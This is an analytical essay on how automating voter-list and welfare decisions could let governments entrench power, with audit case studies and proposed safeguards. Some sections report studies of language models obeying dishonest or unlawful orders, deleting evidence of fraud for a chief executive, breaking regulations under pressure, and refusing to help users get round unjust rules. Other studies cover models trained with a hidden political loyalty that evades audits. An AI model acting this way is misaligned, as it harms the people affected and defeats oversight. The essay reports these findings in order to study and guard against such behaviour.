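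Officials do not decide independently of one another, because the same superiors hire, promote and intimidate them. Still, Madison County's election supervisor declined to use Florida's felon list in 2000, and the St. Louis elections board took no action against its flagged voters. But Louisiana's registrars applied the interpretation test as their patrons wished, and a senior Australian official misled the Ombudsman about Robodebt. Officials are an unreliable check on a government, though it can seldom be sure in advance which of them will object.

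### One instruction for every case

In *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?*, Schneier and Sanders argue that automation weakens this check. New leaders struggle to steer a large civil service, but they would find it "trivial" to change the instructions of an AI model that does the same work. Ohio has spent five years using AI to revise its administrative code, deleting millions of words that officials considered outdated or redundant. A government could use the same tool to remove every clause that protects a particular group.

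The same technology can serve opposing policies. One US Medicare programme financially rewards vendors that use AI to quickly reject requests for treatment it considers wasteful. Schneier and Sanders (2025) note in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* that AI could equally speed up the approval of necessary treatment.

Changing an automated system's instructions is easier technically than legally, because an agency may have to publish a new rule first. Whoever edits the instructions can still refuse or keep a copy. But a government would need to persuade only a few people, and the change would reach every office at once.

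### Whether models refuse improper orders

The check that officials provide by refusing improper orders would survive if the models refused too. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared people and machines on a task in which participants earned more by reporting higher die rolls. In one experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for a human or a language model to do the reporting. When the instructions called for complete dishonesty, about half of the human agents refused, although they lost money by doing so, while four language models overwhelmingly obeyed. Warnings made the models less compliant, but the most effective kind was a strongly worded ban written for the specific task, which would be hard to supply for everything an agency does.

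The experiments also showed how people avoid giving a dishonest order. About 95% of participants were honest when they reported their own rolls, and about 75% were when they had to spell out a rule for the machine. When they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy. The stakes were a few cents, so these percentages may not carry over to government. But a minister who can ask a system for maximum savings never has to write down whom it should exclude, and written orders are the best evidence that an exclusion was deliberate.

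*I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) tested a more serious order. Sixteen models monitored staff messages at a fictional bank, with instructions to obey its chief executive and protect profits. The chief executive then told them to delete the messages of an employee who had discovered fraud and was bleeding in the basement. The models obeyed in 105 of 160 runs. Seven models obeyed every time and four never did. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 always deleted the messages, while its later GPT-5.2 always tried to get help for the employee.

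Newer models may refuse more often, but because models differ, a government that wants obedience can choose one that obeys. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) found large failures in twelve models that acted as companies' purchasing assistants. Pressure from managers, pressure from employees and financial incentives each led the models to break regulations. Writing the regulation into a model's instructions was not enough to prevent this, and standard test scores did not predict which models would comply.

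Models also help with most requests to gain power, though less readily when someone else would lose it. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 American and Chinese models on hundreds of requests for help in gaining power or reducing someone else's. It defined power broadly, so the requests concerned wealth, rank and legal standing, in settings from workplaces to governments. The models refused 3.1% of requests in which the user would gain power without anyone else losing it, and 23.6% of those in which the user would take it from others. Each model's average refusal rate fell between about 1% and 35%.

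In tests by Martorell and colleagues, models refused 41.3% of requests to take power from a whole society, but only 13.8% of requests to take it from one individual. Eligibility systems handle people one at a time, so a plan to exclude thousands of voters could reach a model as thousands of decisions about individuals. The test requests also stated their aim openly, whereas an agency could describe the same work as list maintenance. The requests were for advice, and the models' step-by-step reasoning was switched off, so a model that processes case files might behave differently.

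Models do better when an order is plainly illegal. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave eight models 322 prompts designed to elicit violations of the laws of war, and concludes that leading models can already recognise and reject openly unlawful requests. A stricter address check is much harder to recognise as unlawful, because it may well be legal. A model may also refuse a request and still give help that serves the same purpose. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), the chatbot declined to help suppress dissidents and then described how a government could use surveillance data to identify protest organisers.

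Some developers try to train refusal into their models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. A passage quoted in the law review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, and says Claude should refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks. But an earlier version of the article, *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), reports that this constitution did not govern the models Anthropic supplied to the US military. The article also credits Anthropic with resisting the government more forcefully than any major AI company had before. A supplier can therefore act as a check too, unless the government finds another supplier.

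### What language models add to matching

The systems behind the voter checks and welfare scandals described earlier relied on matching, arithmetic and risk scores. A language model can also read a letter, hearing notes or a caseworker's comments. This could help citizens, since a model could recognise that Md and Mohammed are the same name, or understand a claimant's explanation of why her wages were irregular.

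AI could also find opponents without a list of petition signatures. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two language models could tell Republicans from Democrats by what they had written online. The researchers used 3,511 members of a debating site who had stated their party, and about 2,000 Reddit users whom they classified by their standing in party forums. They measured success with an F1 score, which accounts for both wrong and missed labels. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

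OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.685 on the debating site and 0.799 on Reddit using only non-political posts. It did best when the researchers relied on the posts it was most confident about. Posts about religion, science and health revealed more than posts about sport or music. The models needed no special training for the task, so an agency would not need its own experts or a large set of labelled examples.

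Better guesses about how people will vote would make exclusion more effective. Suppose a system blocks 10,000 votes. If 60% of them would have gone to the opposition, the margin shifts by 2,000 votes. If 80% would have, it shifts by 6,000. An agency would probably guess correctly less than 80% of the time, because the Reddit users Lee and colleagues studied were active in party forums, and most people care less about politics. The agency would also need to link the text to named voters, and a benefits file is usually less revealing than years of online comments.

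A model might also treat people differently by party without being told to. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers gave ChatGPT remarks by invented people without stating their politics, and its answers shifted to match the views it inferred. The experiment tested conversation, not eligibility decisions, but it suggests how political bias could arise by accident. Bias can also be deliberate and concealed. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), Lamerton and Roger trained models to favour one politician under narrow conditions and otherwise behave normally.

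A language model could also easily write a polished, individual explanation for every refusal, whereas Southern registrars kept no record of their reasons. The stated reason might have little to do with what produced the decision. Each applicant would have to rebut a plausible letter about her own case, and could not easily see that thousands of similar people had received one.

### A model of lawful-looking abuse

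Peterson uses a mathematical model to examine when this kind of automation becomes dangerous. In the model, one government builds an automated review process and a later government, perhaps an authoritarian one, inherits it. Some actions are clearly legal, some are clearly illegal, and many are arguable. The later government can draft an arguable action, run it through the process, and revise it until a version passes.

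The chance that at least one harmful action passes and lasts long enough to matter is

1 − exp(−μ), where μ = μ₀ + η × *x* × *s*.

*x* is the share of official decisions that go through the automated process. Codification, *s*, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the agency has turned its judgements into fixed, repeatable criteria. μ₀ is the risk that exists without a standardised process, and η measures how easily insiders can exploit such a process. The formula treats successful actions as random events that occur μ times on average, so exp(−μ) is the chance that none occur.

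Peterson gives no measured values, so the ones here are only illustrative. Let μ₀ be 0.05 and η be 0.5. If a fifth of decisions are automated and codification is 0.5, μ is 0.10 and the chance of success is about 10%. If four-fifths are automated and codification is 0.9, μ rises to 0.41 and the chance to about 34%. With codification at 0.9, to keep the chance of success below 25%, a country could automate at most about 53% of its decisions.

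Large systems need to codify their criteria because staff can examine only so many doubtful cases. If an agency automates four-fifths of its caseload and can manually review a tenth of the total, staff can look at no more than one in eight automated cases, and fixed criteria have to settle the rest.

Codification also has a protective effect. Written criteria and records make open lawbreaking easier to detect, and the first rules help most. Suppose that without any codification, open abuse would succeed half the time, and that its chance falls in proportion to exp(−3*s*), a form Peterson uses for illustration. With four-fifths of decisions automated and the other values unchanged, the risks are:

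| Codification | Open abuse succeeds | Lawful-looking abuse succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 50% | 5% | 52% |
| Half (0.5) | 11% | 22% | 31% |
| Full (1) | 2% | 36% | 38% |

The first row is a benchmark, since an agency could hardly run such a large system without fixed criteria. Total risk is lowest near the middle. Beyond that point, extra rules deter little more lawbreaking but make it easier for insiders to learn what will pass. Even so, full codification is much safer than none in this example, so the model does not support a return to unchecked discretion.

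Peterson's answer is to separate two things that usually come together. Records that help outside overseers reduce the risk, while stable feedback that helps insiders refine their attempts increases it. Three safeguards follow:

- **Fewer attempts:** limits on how many versions of an action political leaders can put through the process.
- **Separate testing:** an independent reviewer, so that leaders cannot easily turn the results of a test into a policy that will pass.
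- **Faster remedies:** courts and appeals that reverse a harmful action before it has much effect.

In the 34% example, halving only the number of attempts lowers the risk to about 19%, and halving only the strength of the link between testing and use lowers it to about 21%. Halving both, along with the chance that a harmful action lasts, lowers the risk to about 6%. But these safeguards take time to build, and governments under pressure to cut costs often expand automation first. Later governments may only partly undo the expansion, because large systems are expensive to take apart.

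The conclusions depend on untested assumptions. The model treats each decision point as a separate chance to succeed. Peterson thinks this may understate the risk, since agencies often share software and a trick that works in one might work in another. The model also assumes that codification leaves plenty of arguable cases. If clear rules removed those cases quickly enough, more codification could remain protective throughout.

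The number of successes a government needs matters even more. The 34% is the chance of at least one, but one rule that gets past review will rarely decide an election. If a government needed two, its chance under the same formula would be about 6%. Peterson predicts that after a change of government, contested actions will pass review more often in heavily automated agencies, especially where insiders can test many versions quickly. Researchers could check this but do not appear to have done so.

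### The case for fixed rules

Officials have done a great deal of harm through their discretion, and Louisiana's voter registrars are the clearest example. A fixed test with published answers would have stopped them from asking one man about worship and the next about legal writs. A fixed procedure would also have stopped Florida's county supervisors from treating voters differently from one county to the next in 2000.

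Automation can also leave better evidence. If a system stores every input, instruction and decision, an investigator can find out when the criteria changed and who changed them. Outsiders can also give a model the same case twice with one detail altered, which nobody could do with a registrar in 1956. Martorell and colleagues ran a similar test by swapping the nationalities in their requests, and refusal rates differed by at most 1.7 percentage points between the American and Chinese sides. About half of Köbis and colleagues' human agents went along with complete dishonesty, so comparisons between obedient machines and civil servants should not assume that the civil servants would all follow their conscience.

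But fixed rules protect people only from the official who applies them. Officials needed almost no judgement to apply Louisiana's grandfather clause, because its drafters had built the exclusion into the cutoff date. Giving a vague standard to a language model would not turn the standard into a fixed rule either. A model that judged whether an applicant had given a "reasonable interpretation" of the constitution would still be exercising discretion, under criteria that somebody else could adjust.

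*AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2025) finds that inspectors and caseworkers keep using their judgement after agencies adopt algorithms, mostly to interpret results and handle exceptions. It warns that some discretion may move to less visible places, where fewer people can hold anyone accountable for it. A software contractor who sets an eligibility threshold may affect more people than any clerk does, without meeting any of them.

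Automation can also remove an official's freedom to be lenient. The clerk in Anderson County, Texas, used that freedom to help flagged voters. Models may be less lenient, because according to *Blind Refusal* (2026) they refuse to help users get round rules even when the rules are unjust or absurd.

The best arrangement would probably use fixed public criteria and let staff excuse harmless faults in an application, but not add new grounds for refusal. Staff could still show favouritism by excusing faults only for people they liked, so they would have to record each exception.

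### Accounts of gradual loss of power

Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that states serve their citizens partly because of elections and partly because they need people to pay taxes, fight and run offices. If AI did most of that work, governments would have less reason to listen to them. They compare the result to countries that live on oil revenue, where rulers depend less on taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. AI officials would also appeal to rulers because, if kept under control, they would not build rival power bases or object on grounds of conscience.

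This forecast is based largely on historical comparisons and covers far more than eligibility decisions. Elections could still restrain a government that no longer depended on its staff. But that safeguard is harder to rely on when voter lists are automated, because the same system could both replace the officials who might object and decide who may vote.

Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, doubts that leaders would necessarily gain. Niu uses the example of imperial China, where emperors kept the final say but could not read every report. In the Tang dynasty, palace eunuchs at first carried urgent military messages but came to decide which ones the emperor saw first. An AI system that ranks files and drafts decisions could put its designers in a similar position, with ministers approving whatever reaches them. Schneier and Sanders expect leaders to control their agencies more tightly.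 Both accounts could be right in different places, depending on whether leaders can check what the system has left out.

Niu also compared countries from 2016 to 2024 and found fewer publicly recorded AI failures in those with more capable and more digital governments, after accounting for the growth of their AI industries. Niu suggests that well-run administrations may resolve failures internally before the public hears of them. The same pattern would appear if these administrations made fewer mistakes, so the data cannot show that anyone hid a failure.

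If such systems work well, voters might accept them for a long time. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) reports a British survey experiment on tax, welfare and bail decisions. Descriptions of efficient AI raised people's trust in government but lowered their sense of control. Trust dropped sharply only when the descriptions stressed that people could not understand the decisions, challenge them or easily go back to human officials.

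## What an audit can and cannot detect

Voters may trust an efficient system without knowing whether it treats both political sides alike. Outside auditors can check this, but how much they find depends on what the agency lets them see.

| What auditors examine | Access they need | What they can find | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and code | The rules in force, the thresholds, the software and some realistic records | Suspicious criteria, proxies and faulty arithmetic | Wrong data, and what staff do after a flag |
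| Outcomes | Individual decisions, each person's group and a reliable check of who was eligible | Unequal rates of false rejection | The reason for the inequality |
| Changes to the rules | Dated versions, test results, instructions and internal messages | What officials knew, when they knew it and which alternatives they turned down | Anything nobody wrote down |

Anyone who read Robodebt's rules could have spotted the income averaging, but establishing that officials had received a legal warning about it required a royal commission with access to internal documents.

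### Reading the code: Rotterdam and France

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the benefit rules and investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent nearly two years obtaining the model and its code. The city refused to release the training data, then accidentally included it in the files behind some charts.

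The reporters had a working model, so they made two copies of the training data, recorded everyone as having poor Dutch in one and good Dutch in the other, and scored both. The model flagged people about 2.2 times as often when their records listed poor Dutch. Nothing else differed between the copies, so the language entries caused the gap. Language was also the strongest proxy for ethnicity that the reporters could find among the model's 315 inputs.

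The reporters did not have the results of past investigations, so they could show that poor Dutch raised a person's score, but not how often the model wrongly flagged people who spoke Dutch poorly. Rotterdam's code included a script to check whether some groups were over-represented among high scores, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the city paused the model in 2021 after outside auditors found that residents could not tell whether it had flagged them and that some of its data risked biased results.

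France's family benefits agency, Cnaf, scores more than 13 million households. For *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Le Monde obtained complete code only for models the agency had stopped using by 2020. In the 2014–2020 model, the average score was 0.66 for a person who worked and received disability benefit and 0.33 for a family with a stable income. These averages were calculated across possible combinations of answers, not real households. Most of the households the agency's later model flagged had scored 0.6 or more.

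Oddly, the code also raised a household's score if the household had last emailed the agency three or four months earlier, and lowered it again at five months. The agency's director confirmed that the agency had never audited its models for bias.

In January 2026 Cnaf published the code of a new model, including the weight of every variable. *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) explains that Cnaf left out nationality, gender and address. Anyone can now check the formula, but finding out whom it selects also requires data on households.

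Some of that data appears in Cnaf's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025), the minutes of an ethics working group. Under the old model, single parents accounted for 27% of large, long-running overpayments but 49% of the top 1% of scores. About 31% of single-parent households had a long-running overpayment, against 18% of all households, and ranking can magnify such a difference because inspectors start at the top of the list. The working group expected the single-parent share of checks to fall to between 40% and 43% if the agency checked five times as many households. Random selection would remove the distortion, but the agency would find fewer overpayments per check.

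La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, and 14 other organisations have asked France's highest administrative court to end Cnaf's scoring. According to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), the national rights ombudsman told the court that the algorithm discriminates. In a later filing, *Mémoire en observations* (2026), the challengers report that Cnaf dismissed its own statisticians' study of the scores as unreliable. The challengers had also asked for the model that Cnaf had just replaced, but had received no answer when they filed. Outsiders need both versions to measure the effect of the change.

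### Comparing errors between groups

An outcome audit compares false-rejection rates, the share of eligible people in each group whom the system refused. Auditors must first determine who was eligible without relying on the system's decisions, ideally by checking a random sample of cases by hand.

Two samples will differ a little by chance. Auditors commonly accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no real difference (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size (the power). If the true false-rejection rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of eligible people they need in each group is about

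7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 7.84 comes from the chosen significance level and power. To tell a rate of 2% from one of 3%, auditors need

7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) / 0.0001 ≈ 3,800

eligible people in each group. To tell 2% from 2.2%, they need about 80,600.

A gap of 0.2 percentage points between two parties' supporters could still matter in a very close election. If each party had a million eligible supporters, one would lose 2,000 more voters than the other. An audit with 3,800 people in each group would detect that gap less than one time in ten, so a clean result from a small audit rules out only large gaps. Auditors who compare 20 pairs of groups should also expect about one false alarm, even when the system treats everyone alike.

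A large audit of a voter list takes less work than rechecking everyone in both groups. Nearly everyone on a list is eligible, so auditors can take the size of each group from the list and recheck only the people the system refused. With false rejection rates of 2% and 2.2%, two groups of 80,600 would contain about 3,400 false rejections in total. In a benefits programme, where more applicants are ineligible, auditors would also have to check a sample of approvals.

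### Outcome audits in Amsterdam and Sweden

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. A flag could lead to a home visit or a demand for bank statements, but it was not itself a refusal. Lighthouse Reports obtained error counts by group for the city's original model.

| Applicants wrongly flagged | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| As a share of those who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
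| As a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| As a share of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first two measures, and Dutch applicants did worse on the last. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data needed investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch applicants. When groups differ like this, reducing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another. The share of eligible people refused is usually the best measure for voting or benefits, because it is an eligible person's risk of being wrongly refused. But calculating it correctly requires an accurate record of who was eligible, and the city admitted that its caseworkers' labels were partly subjective.

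Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. It gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, which removed most of the gap between Western and non-Western nationals. Amsterdam stated in a public register entry that the model treated groups more equally than the city's existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

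The city then used the model on real applications from June to August 2023, and the bias reversed. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations but did not find problems much more reliably than caseworkers did. The city dropped it that November. Nobody appears to have intended the reversal, so even an honest audit before launch needs repeating once a system is in use.

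For privacy reasons, the city ran the reporters' tests itself and sent them only totals. The reporters saw no sign of altered figures but could not have ruled it out, and the city failed to reproduce some of its own earlier results. A government with something to hide could abuse this arrangement.

Sweden's social insurance agency was far less open. It scored parents who claimed benefit for staying home with a sick child, and for three years it refused requests for information about its models. As reporters explain in *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine*, they eventually obtained data from the agency's supervisory body on 6,129 parents investigated in 2017. The model had picked 5,082 of them, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. The reporters needed the random cases because model-selected cases alone could not show how often other parents made mistakes.

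In the random sample, women made no more mistakes than men, but the model selected them more than 1.5 times as often. Among parents who had made no mistake, it flagged women 1.7 times as often as men, and people with a foreign background 2.4 times as often as others. The random sample was small, however. If half the sample were women and about a fifth of claims contained a mistake, it would reliably reveal a difference between the sexes' mistake rates only if the gap were about seven percentage points or more. That uncertainty hardly affects the figures on wrongful flags, because most parents of either sex had made no mistake.

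The agency had designed its own fairness test, and this model would have passed it. A group failed the first step only if its share of the flagged cases was double or half its share of the random sample, or differed from it by more than 30 percentage points. If women were half of the random sample, they could make up almost 80% of those flagged without failing this step. A group that did fail could still pass at a second step. Auditors who accept an agency's definition of fairness may therefore learn very little about whether its model is fair.

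Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, began examining the model in June 2025. The agency using the model stopped that summer, telling Computer Weekly that it wanted to assess whether the model complied with the EU's AI Act. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) closed the case in November because the model was no longer in use, without ruling on whether the earlier use had been lawful. A government could exploit the same gap by keeping a biased system in use through an election and withdrawing it when an inquiry began.

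### When nobody has recorded party

The most important comparison for detecting entrenchment is between supporters of different parties, and it is often the hardest to make. Some American states record people's party when they register to vote, but many other places do not, and benefits agencies have no good reason to ask.

Auditors can use local election results instead, but these blur the difference. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 3% of opposition supporters and 2% of government supporters. In a district where 70% support the opposition, the overall rate is

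0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 2% = 2.7%.

In a district where 30% do, it is 2.3%. The one-point gap shrinks to 0.4 points, so auditors need about 23,900 people in each district instead of 3,800.

District figures can also make a system look politically biased when it isn't. If opposition districts have more tenants, and the system mishandles flat numbers in addresses, it will refuse more people there whichever party they support. Comparing neighbouring districts with similar housing helps, but auditors can never be sure they have accounted for every difference.

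Auditors can survey people about their politics, but a general survey is inefficient, because at a 2% error rate only about 76 of 3,800 eligible people would have been wrongly refused. It is better to survey wrongly refused people separately and compare their politics with those of people the system accepted. If the electorate is evenly split and the system wrongly refuses 3% of one side and 2% of the other, 60% of the wrongly refused will come from the first side. Auditors could detect that imbalance with fewer than 400 people in each group.

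Some people won't answer a survey honestly, or at all. If frightened opposition supporters replied only two-thirds as often as government supporters, an opposition share of 60% would look like 50%, and the results would not show the bias. People whom the system recorded as having moved may also be hard to find. Losing a vote or benefit may also change which party someone supports.

A government could make these audits much easier by recording everyone's party, but it would then hold a list of its opponents, as Venezuela's government did. An independent statistical office could more safely link survey answers to eligibility decisions and publish only totals, though it would also need protection from the government.

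### What cryptographic proofs can add

Agencies often refuse to reveal their rules for fear of fraud, or their data for privacy reasons. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll and colleagues, 2017) proposes cryptographic tools that let outsiders check some properties of a system without seeing all of it.

The agency first commits to its rule by putting the rule and a random number through a mathematical function and publishing the output. Nobody can work out the rule from the output, and the agency cannot practically produce a different rule that matches it. The agency commits to each person's data in the same way. With every decision, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone verify that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives that decision. The proof reveals neither the rule nor the data.

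Kroll and colleagues call the resulting property procedural regularity, meaning that the agency fixed its rule in advance and applied it consistently. Checking for it would expose an official who secretly used a stricter threshold in opposition districts. But if the committed rule itself set a stricter threshold for those districts, every proof of compliance would still be valid. Louisiana could have proved that it applied its grandfather clause correctly to every man. Robodebt could also have passed, because a proof can show that the software calculated correctly from the stored data, but not that averaging income is fair or that the data are accurate.

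Newer systems can also prove a fairness statistic. *FairZK* (2025) describes how to prove a secret model's fairness score without revealing the model. *ZK-SR117* (2026) tested a similar approach on 32,768 American mortgage application records, in 32 batches that each took under four seconds to prove. In data set aside for testing, the proved gap between groups was within 0.0029 of the true value. This gap is the difference in how often groups received a given decision, not in how often they were wrongly rejected. Someone still has to choose the right statistic and find out who was eligible.

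An agency can also cheat if it knows the test data in advance. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a model's supplier could forge training data so that the model passed an audit with over 99% accuracy but scored below 30% on fresh data of the same kind, even though the cryptography worked correctly. Six of the nine published schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable. To prevent this, they propose making the supplier commit to its model before it is tested on data the supplier could not have seen.

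Cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant behaviour in it that no practical test of its answers will find. It is much harder to hide anything in a short published formula such as Cnaf's, which is a good reason to prefer simple rules for decisions about voting.

### Safeguards against a government acting in bad faith

A government that wants to hide a bias can withhold code, supply false totals or delete records. Several proposals would make this harder, though they have drawbacks.

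One safeguard is to keep evidence of the logs outside the agency, because an agency with the only copy can alter it after an election. Each day, the agency could send a court and the opposition parties a cryptographic commitment, a short code that would no longer match the day's log if someone changed it. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017) describes a version that uses a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single participant can easily rewrite, so that nobody can back-date a record even though its contents stay secret. A commitment can expose tampering but can't recover a deleted log, so someone outside the agency also needs an encrypted copy. That copy would be a target for hackers, and a government could replace its keeper, as Hungary did with its data protection commissioner. Splitting the key between several institutions reduces both risks but slows honest investigations.

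Auditors cannot tell from logs whether the data behind a decision were true, so staff outside the agency should also recheck some refusals and removals by hand. Suppose an agency hides 500 wrongful removals in a total of 50,000. If outsiders recheck 300 at random, the chance that they find at least one wrongful removal is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. On average they would find about three, which is enough to justify a larger inquiry but not to prove a political motive. The outsiders must draw the sample, and only after the agency has committed to its decisions, or officials could alter the chosen cases first. Rechecks take skilled staff time and intrude on people's privacy, though 300 cases is a small burden for a state.

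Publishing every rule change with its date would help auditors distinguish deliberate design from accident. The record would have to cover thresholds, data sources and instructions to staff as well as the code. With such a record, auditors could have explained the sudden drop in West Bengal's count of flagged voters.

Agencies object that publishing their rules helps people cheat. This is of some concern for fraud scores, but much less for voter lists, since a person can't easily exploit a rule about misspelt names. An agency that needs secrecy could publish a commitment to the rule immediately and reveal the rule itself later, but before the election is over. Peterson's warning that insiders can learn what passes review also applies to published rules, which is another reason to choose rechecks at random. For the riskiest changes, a country could require advance approval, as the Voting Rights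 Act once did in much of the South.

A ban on removals near elections protects voters even if auditors find nothing. America's 90-day rule is the obvious model. The same rule in West Bengal would have blocked the 2.7 million removals after adjudication, which all fell within 90 days of the vote, but not the millions of earlier removals in December. Some ineligible people would stay on the list for a few more months, so a sensible ban would still allow removals for a confirmed death or at a voter's own request. A government could respond to the ban by removing people on the last permitted day or by leaving new registrations unprocessed.

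Automatic restoration would deal with slow appeals. If a tribunal had not decided a removed voter's case by a fixed date before the election, the voter would return to the list provisionally. The government would then have a reason to fund the tribunals properly, whereas at present it can gain from a backlog.

In West Bengal, about 91% of the appeals decided by August ended with the person on the list. If the same share of undecided appellants were eligible, restoring them all would admit roughly one ineligible person for every ten eligible ones. By the earlier formula for weighing errors, keeping them all off would make sense only to someone who thought that including an ineligible voter was about ten times as harmful as excluding an eligible one. The undecided cases may be weaker, but if more than half of these appellants were eligible, restoring them all would still do less harm than keeping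 them all off, assuming the two errors are equally harmful.

The main objection is that ineligible people could appeal just to get back on the list. Officials could set appellants' ballots aside and count them only after deciding the appeals, but that would delay close results and give officials another chance to discard votes. Benefits are harder to restore during an appeal, because a claimant who then loses may owe money she has already spent. The Dutch childcare affair is a warning against reclaiming all such money, so the state would probably have to write off some payments.

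A governing majority could repeal any of these safeguards or underfund the people who run them. Putting the election rules in a constitution makes them harder to repeal, but it also makes mistakes in them harder to correct. It may be better to put the ban on late removals and the right to restoration in the constitution, and leave sample sizes and technical standards to ordinary law.
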